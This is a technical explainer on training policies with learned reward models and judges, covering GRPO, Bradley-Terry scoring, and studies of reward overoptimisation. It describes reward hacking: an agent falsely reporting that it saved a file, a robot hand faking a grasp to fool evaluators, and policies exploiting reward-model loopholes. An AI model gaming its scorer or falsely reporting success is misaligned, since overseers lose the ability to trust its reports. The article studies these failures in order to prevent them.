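# Reinforcement learning from learned trajectory rewards when success cannot be verified

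## What a learned trajectory reward is and how a policy is trained on it

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, the attempt receives a numerical score called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In chess, the reward is easy to compute because the rules determine who won. Nobody has a comparable rule for judging whether a summary is good or a kitchen is properly tidied. For such tasks, developers use a second model to score each whole attempt. This score is called a learned trajectory reward, and reinforcement learning trains the first model to maximise it.

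The model being trained is called the policy. Formally, a policy assigns a probability to every available action in every situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A trajectory is the record of one complete attempt, including its observations, actions and final output. For a chatbot, this is just the response to a prompt, while for an agent that operates a computer, it includes every screenshot and click. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definition of a trajectory's return as the sum of the rewards along the way, with later rewards usually discounted. When the only reward arrives at the end, the return is that one score, apart from any discounting.

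A verifiable reward comes from a fixed check of the outcome. To train its reasoning model R1, DeepSeek used a rule to check the final answer to each mathematics problem and ran programs against predefined test cases (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). A reward model instead learns from trajectories that someone has labelled or compared, and then scores trajectories that nobody has reviewed. A judge is a general-purpose model, sometimes trained further for the job, that receives a trajectory and written instructions for scoring it.

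Developers generally use a check instead of a learned reward when one is available. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for R1's reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. General requests had no such check, so DeepSeek used preference-based rewards for them, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning.

### When there is no usable check

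Developers use learned scores on tasks with subjective criteria, but also on tasks where success is objective. The usual distinction between verifiable and non-verifiable tasks is therefore too coarse. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026), for example, calls a task verifiable when there is a definitive ground truth for measuring correctness, and non-verifiable when the criteria are subjective, as with aesthetics or creativity.

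For some tasks, nobody can write a check for success. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, but it is not clear which function, and a simple approximation often yields behaviour that scores well on the formula but isn't what the person wanted. They instead trained policies on people's comparisons of short video clips. Other tasks are hard to check because they are subjective and because they have too many acceptable results. An instruction to draw a picture has unlimited acceptable results, and *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that no rule can judge them. Training on a reward model or judge is still the main method for non-verifiable tasks, according to *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges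 in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026).

In other cases a check is possible but impractical to run on every attempt. A person watching an agent can often tell whether it did the job, but reinforcement learning may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and Christiano and colleagues considered direct human scoring prohibitively expensive at that scale. Automatic checks can be impractical too. A script that checks a computer-use agent (a model that operates ordinary software through the screen) has to read the application's internal state, so every application needs its own parser, and the parser breaks when the application is updated. For coding agents, the burden is executing each attempt in a sandbox, which Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) name in *SWE-RM* as one limit on the scale of training.

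Sometimes a check is easy to run but wrong too often. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. In one audit, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference answer. In another, an iterative attacker found a patch that was known to be incorrect but passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software bugs. Shum and colleagues note that tests from real code repositories can also be overly specific or unrelated to the bug. Checks can also become outdated. For example, a script that compares answers with the name of a company's chief executive will mark right answers wrong once the company appoints a new one.

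These situations overlap. A script that checks success on a live website, for example, can be both expensive and unreliable. The distinction still matters because it determines what anyone can find out after training. If a check is expensive, researchers can still run it on a few hundred attempts at the end. If it is unreliable, they can repair it or have people re-examine a sample of its results. If nobody can define success, the best available measure is more human opinion, which is usually also what the reward was built from.

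### Building the scorer

One way to obtain scores is never to ask anyone for a score. People see two trajectories, A and B, and pick the better one, which Christiano and colleagues found easier for them in some domains than giving absolute numbers. A neural network assigns each trajectory a score r, and the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking by paired comparison, links the scores to the choices:

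P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Only the gap between the two scores counts. A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance that the person prefers A, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Elo ratings in chess rest on the same idea. Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, summed over all the recorded comparisons:

loss = −Σ [μ log P(A preferred to B) + (1 − μ) log P(B preferred to A)]

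Here μ is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if the person chose B, and ½ for a tie. When A leads by 1, a choice of A adds 0.31 to the loss and a choice of B adds 1.31, so surprising choices change the network most. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people still make errors even when one clip is far better than the other. With that correction, the predicted probability of choosing A is 71% when A leads by 1, and it never exceeds 95%, however large the lead.

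The comparisons can also come from a model. To build R1's helpfulness reward, DeepSeek had an earlier model compare each pair of responses four times in random order. DeepSeek chose pairs with a clear winner and responses of comparable length, then trained the reward model on the resulting 66,000 pairs.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. If every comparison involves two responses to the same prompt, adding a different constant for each prompt also changes nothing. A score of 3 on one question and 2 on another therefore does not show which answer was better, and *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) counts this among the weaknesses of such models. No particular score means success either, because the better of two trajectories wins the comparison even if both failed.

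A classifier avoids this problem by learning from success labels. To build one for coding agents, Shum and colleagues had several models attempt real software problems and labelled each trajectory by running the tests that came with the problem. They then trained a language model to read the full trajectory and output a single token, YES for solved or NO for unsolved. The score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. If the model gives 0.6 to YES and 0.2 to NO, the score is 0.75. One can read this score as a chance of success and compare it across tasks. However, the labels came from tests, whose flaws partly motivated the work, so the classifier may learn to reproduce the tests' mistakes.

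A developer can set up a judge without labelled trajectories by giving a general model a written description of success and the trajectory to score. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reproduces the prompt of RoboReward, a model that scores videos of robots. Under this prompt, the model is to grade only the final state, on a scale of 1 to 5: 1 if nothing relevant to the command has changed, 4 if the result misses a single minor requirement, and 5 if it meets every requirement. RoboReward was also trained on a large robotics dataset, so the distinction between a judge and a reward model is unclear in practice.

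Judges can compare responses as well as grade them. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a system that does both. A reasoning model outputs its confidence that a response beats a fixed reference response, and a separate judge grades research reports against a rubric, a list of written criteria, marking each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. DeepSeek no longer uses scalar reward models for its hard-to-verify tasks. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the policy itself judges responses using rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge as well as to answer.

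Comparing seems easier than grading for models, as it is for people. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) reports a test in which two language models assessed descriptions of simulated landings. Both agreed with the true reward more often when they compared descriptions than when they graded each one separately. The stronger model's grades bunched at the extremes, with 274 descriptions at 0 and 731 at 9, and half the pairs tied. The usual training algorithm learns only from differences in score, so it learns nothing from a tie.

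### From scores to updates

That algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It belongs to an older family, the policy-gradient methods. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) gives their common formula, which in simplified notation reads:

gradient = average over trajectories of Σ A · ∇ log π(token | everything before it)

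The sum runs over all the tokens in a trajectory. The term ∇ log π is the direction in which to move the model's parameters to make a token more likely, and A, the advantage, sets how hard to push. A negative advantage makes the token less likely. The simplest choice is to use the raw reward as the advantage, but this makes for noisy updates. GRPO's predecessor, PPO, reduced the noise by measuring each result against an expected score, for which it needed a second network about as large as the policy. GRPO does without that network. The policy attempts the same task several times (64 times in DeepSeekMath, 16 in R1), and the group's own average serves as the expectation:

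advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

For example, two of eight attempts at one task succeed, and a judge accepts those two and, by mistake, one of the failures. The mean score is 3/8, or 0.375. The standard deviation is 0.48 if the variance is computed by dividing by the group size, as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025).

| Attempts | Actual result | Judge's score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
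| 2 | success | 1 | +1.29 |
| 1 | failure | 1 | +1.29 |
| 5 | failure | 0 | −0.77 |

The false success gets the same push as the true ones because the actual result never enters the calculation. With a perfect judge, the two successes would have received +1.73 and all six failures −0.58, so the mistake also weakens the push on the true successes. If the judge instead accepts only one of the two successes and no failures, that attempt gets +2.65. The other success gets −0.38, the same as the failures, so training discourages it too.

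Dividing by the standard deviation can turn a small difference in graded scores into a large advantage. Suppose all eight attempts fail, and the judge gives seven of them 0.01 and the eighth 0.03. The eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone success would get among seven failures. Agnihotri and Kapoor leave out the division, so a small difference in score produces a small advantage, here +0.0175. If all eight scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

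Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, so a positive value reinforces all the steps equally and a negative one discourages them all equally (*InT*, 2026). This is crude but workable for a short answer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys attempts to do better and describes one setup in which agents fixing software bugs averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. If an attempt that long receives a negative advantage, one wrong tool call at turn 3 is penalized no more than the dozens of correct actions after it. Using a judge that grades individual steps does not automatically solve this. The judge of Wan and colleagues scores each step, but by default the average of those scores goes into the trajectory's total, and GRPO again gives every step the same advantage.

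Suppose that in the example's false success, the agent found the right spreadsheet and filled in the right cells, but never saved the file and reported that it had. The search, the typing and the false report all get +1.29. Over many groups this partly evens out, because steps that appear equally often in accepted and rejected attempts get pushed down about as much as up. Steps that tend to go with acceptance still get a net push up, including false reports if they help to win acceptance.

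GRPO limits the size of each update by clipping, which stops pushing a token's probability once it has changed by more than a set proportion in the favoured direction. Training can be restrained further by a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the trained policy's behaviour has moved from its starting point. The divergence is the average, over text the trained policy writes, of the logarithm of how many times likelier that policy is to write the text than the original was. It is zero when the two policies are identical. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the full objective as the expected score minus λ times the KL divergence, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty should preserve earlier abilities and leave the policy less room to exploit the scorer's flaws, but it is often weak. R1's developers set its weight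 at 0.001 and replaced the reference policy with the latest one every 400 steps, so it restrained only recent movement. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) reports that many implementations drop the penalty entirely.

### Measuring the scorer and the policy

Training raises a proxy reward, which stands in for the success that people want. Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the proxy without achieving that success. Skalse and colleagues illustrate how easily a proxy allows this with a robot that cleans a house. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, but the robot's reward counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic therefore earns more reward than cleaning only the other two rooms (1 against 0), although the owner values it less (1 against 2). They call a proxy hackable if any two policies show such a reversal, even if training never produces that reversal.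 *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking as occurring only when the optimised policy ends up with less true reward than the policy it started from. Under that definition, a policy that improves a little and gets the rest of its proxy gain by faking success is not reward hacking, which seems too lenient for judging what a policy has learned.

A scorer makes a false positive when it scores a failed trajectory as a success, and a false negative when it scores a successful one as a failure. Rules that match answers mostly make false negatives, while language-model judges tend to make false positives. Gupta and Joshi cite results on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, where a rule-based checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, and a language-model judge had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. In *OSReward* (2026), judges of computer-use agents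 also erred mostly by accepting incomplete tasks.

How much harm an error rate does depends on whether the errors have a pattern. If they strike at random, the average difference in score between a success and a failure shrinks from 1 to

J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate)

For the MATH-500 judge, J would be about 0.5, which in theory slows learning but doesn't change its direction. Errors with a pattern are more dangerous, because a policy can learn to produce the pattern. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers rigged a checker for arithmetic problems so that the word "python" triggered a false positive. The policy trained with the rigged checker got 0.6% of the problems right, compared with 85.6% when the checker was intact.

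Two further measures describe a scorer as a whole. AUC is the probability that a random successful trajectory scores above a random failed one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely scores match the actual frequency of success. For example, about 80% of the trajectories that score 0.8 should have succeeded. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the scores and those frequencies. The judge in the eight-attempt example has an AUC of 0.92 and an ECE of 0.125, yet a third of what it reinforces is failure. Good calibration alone does not make a judge useful for training. A judge that gave all eight attempts a score of 0.25 would be perfectly calibrated on that group, but the policy would learn nothing from it.

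These numbers must come from a reference evaluation, a more trusted measure of success that is separate from the scorer and not used in the training reward. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that using the same family of judge for the reward and the final test makes the test circular. A different judge, a sample of human verdicts or a verifiable proxy task is more credible.

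Agnihotri and Kapoor could check their scorer unusually well because they trained on mathematics problems with known answers, which they hid from the scorer. Training on the scorer's rewards raised their small language model from 72.2% to 76.8% on MATH-500, compared with 76.9% when the answer key supplied the reward. Random rewards added only 0.65 points, so not just any reward would have produced the gain. They also checked the scorer's calibration on the policy's own attempts during training. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.074, about half that of a judge built on the same underlying model but read in the ordinary way. On problems that the untrained policy mostly failed, the scorer was overconfident, with an average predicted probability of success of 0.28 when the true rate was 0.17.

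## Games and simulated robots trained on human comparisons of video clips

Agnihotri and Kapoor could check their scorer because they hid known answers from it. Christiano and colleagues did the same in 2017, in the experiments that made human comparisons practical for reinforcement learning. They chose video games and simulated robots, where a true reward exists, and hid that reward from both the policy and the reward model. People instead compared short clips of the policy's behaviour, and the researchers used the true reward as the reference for evaluation.

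Earlier systems had also learned from comparisons, but they handled small problems, often with features that researchers had coded by hand. Christiano and colleagues used neural networks to learn Atari games from screen images and to control simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom. These results are now too old to show much about what the method can do. The reward model for the robots, for example, had two layers of 64 units. The ways in which the learned rewards failed are more relevant today.

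### The training loop

Three processes ran at the same time, without waiting for one another. The first ran the policy and trained it with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to increase the predicted reward. The second took pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour and sent them to a person to compare. The third kept fitting the reward model to the person's answers, so the reward changed while the policy was training on it.

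Each clip lasted 1 to 2 seconds, and contractors took 3 to 5 seconds to answer. They could pick either clip, call a tie or say that they couldn't tell. If they couldn't tell, the system discarded the pair. Their instructions were to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only what they saw. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, they were to judge movement to the right first and use height as the tiebreaker. Contractors had to play an Atari game for five minutes before judging it.

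The reward model scored every time step, so the policy got a reward at each step rather than only at the end. A clip's score was the sum of its step scores. An Atari clip had 25 steps, so a clip that scored 0.04 higher per step than another had a total 1 point higher, and the Bradley-Terry formula predicts a 73% chance that a person would prefer it. The comparisons constrain only the sums, so many ways of dividing the credit among the steps fit the same choices. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes the same limit and has people record reasons along with their choices.

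The reward model was an ensemble, usually of three networks. Each network trained on its own random resample of the comparisons, and the system averaged their normalised scores. The training loss also included an assumed 10% chance that a human answered at random.

The system also used the ensemble to choose which pairs to show people. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and kept those on which the networks' predictions differed most. For example, a pair in which the three networks gave the left clip a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being preferred would go to a person before a pair in which all three gave it 70%.

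For the robots, Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of the comparisons from an untrained policy and the rest at a decreasing rate during training. For Atari, they trained the reward model only on the latest 3,000 answers so that new answers would carry enough weight. They also removed other sources of information about the task by blacking out the on-screen score and by no longer ending an attempt when a robot fell over, since that alone would have taught the policy that falling is bad.

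### How close the policies came to the true reward

On eight simulated robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues compared policies trained on 700 human answers with policies trained on the true reward. They also tried 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic answers from a program that always preferred the clip with more true reward. With 700 answers, the policies nearly matched training on the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. On Ant, a four-legged robot, human answers did clearly better than synthetic ones, apparently because the instructions put standing upright first, which helped the robot learn to move. The human results are weak evidence, though, because each task had only one run and one of the researchers supplied the answers for two of the tasks.

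Policies trained with 1,400 synthetic answers did slightly better than policies trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward made the task easier to learn by rewarding behaviour that usually comes before a high reward.

The seven Atari games were harder. In BeamRider and Pong, training on 3,300 synthetic answers matched or approached the results of training on the game's score, but in Breakout and Space Invaders it never did as well as training on the score. Training on 5,500 human answers often worked about as well as training on 40% fewer synthetic ones. In Q*bert, the policy trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, training on human answers worked better than training on the score. A policy that explores at random seldom overtakes a car, so it learns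 little from the score, whereas people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

Each task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's experience. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 answers cost about $36, compared with $25 for computing.

The researchers then trained behaviours for which no reward function existed. They gave 900 answers themselves, in less than an hour, and Hopper learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. The policy trained for about 70 simulated hours, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the backflip, but it produced a less elegant one. With 800 answers, another robot learned to move forward on one leg, and with about 1,300, an Enduro policy learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them. The only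 way to check these results was to watch them, which is a fair test of a backflip because anyone can see whether the robot lands on its foot.

### When the comparisons stop

Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, using synthetic answers. On some tasks, choosing pairs by disagreement was worse than choosing them at random. On the robotics tasks, the reward model learned much more from comparisons of clips than from the same number of comparisons of single frames. Comparisons also worked much better than absolute scores on these tasks, probably because the size of the reward varied so much. In Atari, neither comparisons nor scores were consistently better.

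The most important test gathered all the comparisons at the start of training. The reward model then learned only from early behaviour and captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, some policies trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to win any. They kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

A plausible explanation is that an untrained Pong player loses many points and wins very few, so early clips mostly teach the reward model that losing a point is bad. A model that had learned only this would give −1 for each lost point and 0 for everything else, so an endless rally and a 21–0 win would both score 0. Once the policy could keep the ball in play, it would have no incentive to learn to win points. Comparing a rally with a clip in which the policy happens to score would correct the model, but only if people were still comparing clips at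 that stage of training.

This failure arose because the answers did not cover the policy's later behaviour. Human error cannot explain it, because the synthetic answers were always right, and a shortage of answers is unlikely to, since the total was about the same. Training changes the policy's behaviour, so a reward model that was accurate at the start soon has to score situations that no one has judged. Fresh labels on the policy's current behaviour give the reward model information about those situations. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback*, a post about the same work, describes the human's chance to spot and correct undesired behaviour as crucial to any safety system.

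### A new policy on an old reward model

A year later, in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested how well a finished reward model works by itself. They trained agents on nine games with recordings of expert play and up to 6,800 comparisons. They then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original ones in any game, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. It found loopholes in the reward model, and its predicted reward rose steeply while its game score collapsed.

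When labelling continued during training, Ibarz and colleagues saw only temporary drops of this kind. An annotator can mark an exploit as bad as soon as it becomes common in the clips. The researchers concluded that continued feedback was effective in preventing reward hacking in Atari. However, their test with a frozen reward model both stopped the labelling and used a new agent, so it does not isolate the effect of either change.

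In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) compared the sampler, a policy trained alongside the reward model that supplies its clips, with the relearner, a new policy trained on the frozen reward model. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they trained samplers for between 1 and 8 million steps but always used 2,000 synthetic comparisons. Samplers trained for longer performed better, but relearners trained on the resulting reward models performed worse.

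They hypothesise that a sampler with plenty of practice soon runs well nearly all the time, so most of the clips show good running. Few show how a robot gets from flailing to running, which the reward model must recognise to train a new policy from scratch. The sampler had gone through that stage with earlier versions of the reward model, so the final version only had to keep it running well.

A second experiment shows how a reward model can fail in places where it has few comparisons. In a small grid world with two rooms, the true reward was for staying in the inner room. Samplers typically stayed there, so the reward model saw few comparisons from the outer room. A single network sometimes scored places in the outer room higher than any in the inner room. Some relearners pursued these false rewards and ended with almost no true reward, although others did better than their samplers. Averaging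 five networks flattened the false peaks, and every relearner then did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same with either design, so watching them would not have revealed the difference.

A good policy is therefore weak evidence of a good reward model. The model may be accurate only near the policy's final behaviour and wrong elsewhere, including about the behaviour a policy passes through while learning. This may not matter to someone who only wants a robot to run in one simulator, because they can keep the policy and discard the model. It matters if they want to reuse the model with a stronger algorithm or a different network. McKinney and colleagues argue that a method with this weakness learns a policy and should not count as learning a reward function. Their evidence comes from simple environments, and in another small grid world, extra practice for the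 sampler did not hurt the relearners.

### Faults in the human answers

Collecting more comparisons cannot correct a fault that the evaluators do not see. In the best-known example, which OpenAI reported in 2017, a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera. Evaluators judged this a success because it looked like a grasp on video. The reward model may have learned their judgments accurately, and more comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the behaviour. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

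Annotators can also reward the wrong behaviour even when they can see everything. In Pong and Breakout, the annotator working with Ibarz and colleagues cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent was sometimes rewarded for dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. Annotators also tried to encourage exploration by preferring clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere, but this trapped agents in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. Annotators labelled 5% to 10% of comparisons wrongly by mistake, which had only a minor effect in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

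Such faults can be seen in a game's score. When a task has no score, finding them requires an evaluator who can see more than the labellers did or has a clearer idea of the goal.

### What later work kept and changed

Researchers still use the basic loop with some of the same simulated robots. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) uses the 2017 type of reward model as the standard one and tests it on HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d. Its labels come from a program with deliberate mistakes added. Using programs in place of people slightly inflates results. For example, in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies averaged 78.6 across seven datasets with scripted preferences and 75.5 with human ones.

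General-purpose models increasingly do the labelling. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MAPL*, had a language model compare recorded trajectories of a simulated four-legged robot. When the model gave one overall judgment, it agreed with an expert's reward formula on only 63% of pairs. When it was asked about each criterion separately and queried repeatedly, its agreement with the matching parts of the formula was 88% for speed, 76% for stability and 98% for smoothness. The researchers trained a Bradley-Terry model with a separate output for each criterion and kept updating it on the current policy's behaviour. The resulting policies matched or beat those trained on the expert's formula across four kinds of terrain. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, had a vision-language model rank three to five images at once. Their best version reached an average success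 rate of 86% on simulated manipulation tasks.

Choosing queries by disagreement has not become standard. Ibarz and colleagues dropped it because it was no better than random choice and slowed training. Katkuri and colleagues sample queries at random, as does *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), which otherwise follows the 2017 loop.

The case for updating the reward model has held up, but the hope that updates would prevent reward hacking has not. Freezing does not always end badly. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports a test with frozen reward models in which the severe failure occurred in a single run. There the predicted return rose far above anything achievable while true performance collapsed. (Those models had learned from observed rewards, not comparisons.)

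Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied repeated reward model updates in language models, using a larger reward model in place of human labellers. In each of four rounds, they collected new comparisons of the latest policy's responses and retrained the reward model. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, but the gains diminished after three rounds and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Pooling the comparisons from every round worked better than using only the newest, which fits McKinney and colleagues' finding that a reward model needs examples of poor behaviour as well as good. The most reliable approach also restarted the policy from its original state in each round, because policies that had already over-optimised were hard to recover.

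In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) found that retraining on known exploits did not stop new ones. A language model trained as a clinical counsellor had learned habits that the reward model favoured, such as starting about 60% of its replies with "Okay". The researchers added about 15,000 comparisons that counted against these habits and trained a new policy on the updated reward model. The new policy's score on an outside benchmark rose and then fell again while the predicted reward kept climbing, and most of its exploits were different from the earlier ones. However, the researchers corrected the reward model only once, between two runs, whereas Ibarz and colleagues had recommended continuous labelling.

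Adding penalties during training worked better. Every five steps, a second language model looked for habits that the reward model seemed to favour and wrote penalties for them, which a judge applied to every response. With the original reward model, the counsellor averaged 3.84 on the benchmark over the last quarter of training, compared with 3.39 without penalties, even though its reward-model score was lower.

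## Summaries trained on a model of human preference, and the point where more training hurts

Six years before the clinical counsellor experiments, OpenAI saw policies get worse as their predicted reward rose. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, then deliberately overtrained some to see when people would stop liking the summaries.

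### Learning to summarise from comparisons

ROUGE, the usual automatic measure of summaries, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. Its rankings matched those of human judges for about 57% of pairs of summaries from an ordinary supervised model. For pairs from a policy trained on human feedback, they matched only about 50% of the time, which is no better than chance.

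Stiennon and colleagues relied on human comparisons instead. They used about 123,000 posts, each with a short summary by the person who wrote it. Contractors chose the better of two summaries of a post. Before reading the post, they had to write down what they took each summary to mean, because an ambiguous summary can seem clear to someone who already knows the story.

In an earlier project, labellers had given high ratings to summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. This time the researchers trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their agreement. On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers about which of two summaries was better 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

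The reward model began as a copy of the supervised summariser, with a new output layer that gave each complete summary a single score. The researchers trained it on about 65,000 comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. They then trained the policy with PPO and subtracted a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty encouraged varied output and kept the policy's summaries similar to those the reward model had seen.

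A policy with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way wrote summaries that people preferred to the original posters' 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. A policy with 6.7 billion parameters did even better. Length accounted for about a third of its advantage over supervised training, but after correcting for length, people still preferred its summaries to the posters' about 65% of the time. It also summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, so it had learned more than how to summarise Reddit posts.

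The reward model's scores depended partly on content. It scored original summaries above versions with the people's roles swapped 97% of the time. It was also biased towards longer summaries. When a labeller had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the shorter version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. The model also scored a post's title written twice above the title written once in about 42% of cases.

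### What happened under stronger optimisation

Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies on an earlier version of the reward model, with weaker and weaker KL penalties. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with those written by the original posters. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with more optimisation the human ratings fell behind the reward model's predictions and then declined, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

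The most heavily optimised policy wrote almost the same text about every post. A landlord, an employee or a roommate "stubbornly" did something, this was "negatively effecting" something else, and the summary ended with a profane demand for change and "pls halp". The summaries still conveyed the rough gist of each post, but a reader would immediately see that they were bad.

The reward model also matched labellers' preferences less often on pairs of summaries from the normally trained policy (62%) than on pairs from the supervised model (70%). Some of this drop came from harder comparisons, since agreement among labellers also fell, from 71% to 60%.

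### Measuring the peak with a model in place of people

Locating the peak precisely would take human ratings of many policies at many stages of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses to general instructions, always marking the higher-scoring response as the preferred one. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimised a policy against each proxy and measured the policy's gold score.

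The experiments used two optimisation methods. The first was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The second was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n responses and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Best-of-n changes the distribution of responses without changing the policy's parameters, and the resulting KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the starting policy's gold score to 0. The fitted curves are:

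best-of-n: gold score = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d (a − b log d)

The coefficient a measures the initial benefit of optimisation, and b measures how quickly further optimisation reduces that benefit. Each method has its own coefficients. The second formula does not hold very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

If a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks where the slope of its curve, a − 2bd, is zero, at d = a/2b = 2. The KL divergence there is 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 responses, and the gold score is 1. Choosing the best of 60,000 responses would raise the KL divergence to 10 and lower the gold score to 0.66, even though the proxy score would continue to rise.

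For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b log d − b, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1). The table shows how both peaks move as b decreases. All the coefficients are invented for illustration.

| Method | a | b | KL divergence at the peak | Gold score at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.125 | 16 | 2.00 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
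| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.4 | 20.1 | 1.79 |

In reinforcement learning, *a* stayed about the same for every size of proxy, while *b* fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so the peak came later and was higher. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, and it still fitted when they extended the experiment to 60,000.

More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, though Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not help.

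A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both. The comparison covered only two policy sizes.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may always be better in that data, and the proxy may keep rewarding length well beyond the point where it helps. The endless rallies in Pong had a similar cause. Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Half of any gain in the proxy score is then real on average, so the true score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never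 declines.

The reinforcement learning curve also predicts the benefit of replacing the reward model during training. If k reward models each cover an equal part of the distance d, the final gold score is higher than with a single model by b × d × log k. This assumes that a and b are the same for every model and that the distances can be added together. Log k is 0.69 for two models, 1.10 for three and 1.39 for four, so each extra model adds less, which is consistent with the diminishing gains that Wolf and colleagues found.

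### The limits of a synthetic gold standard

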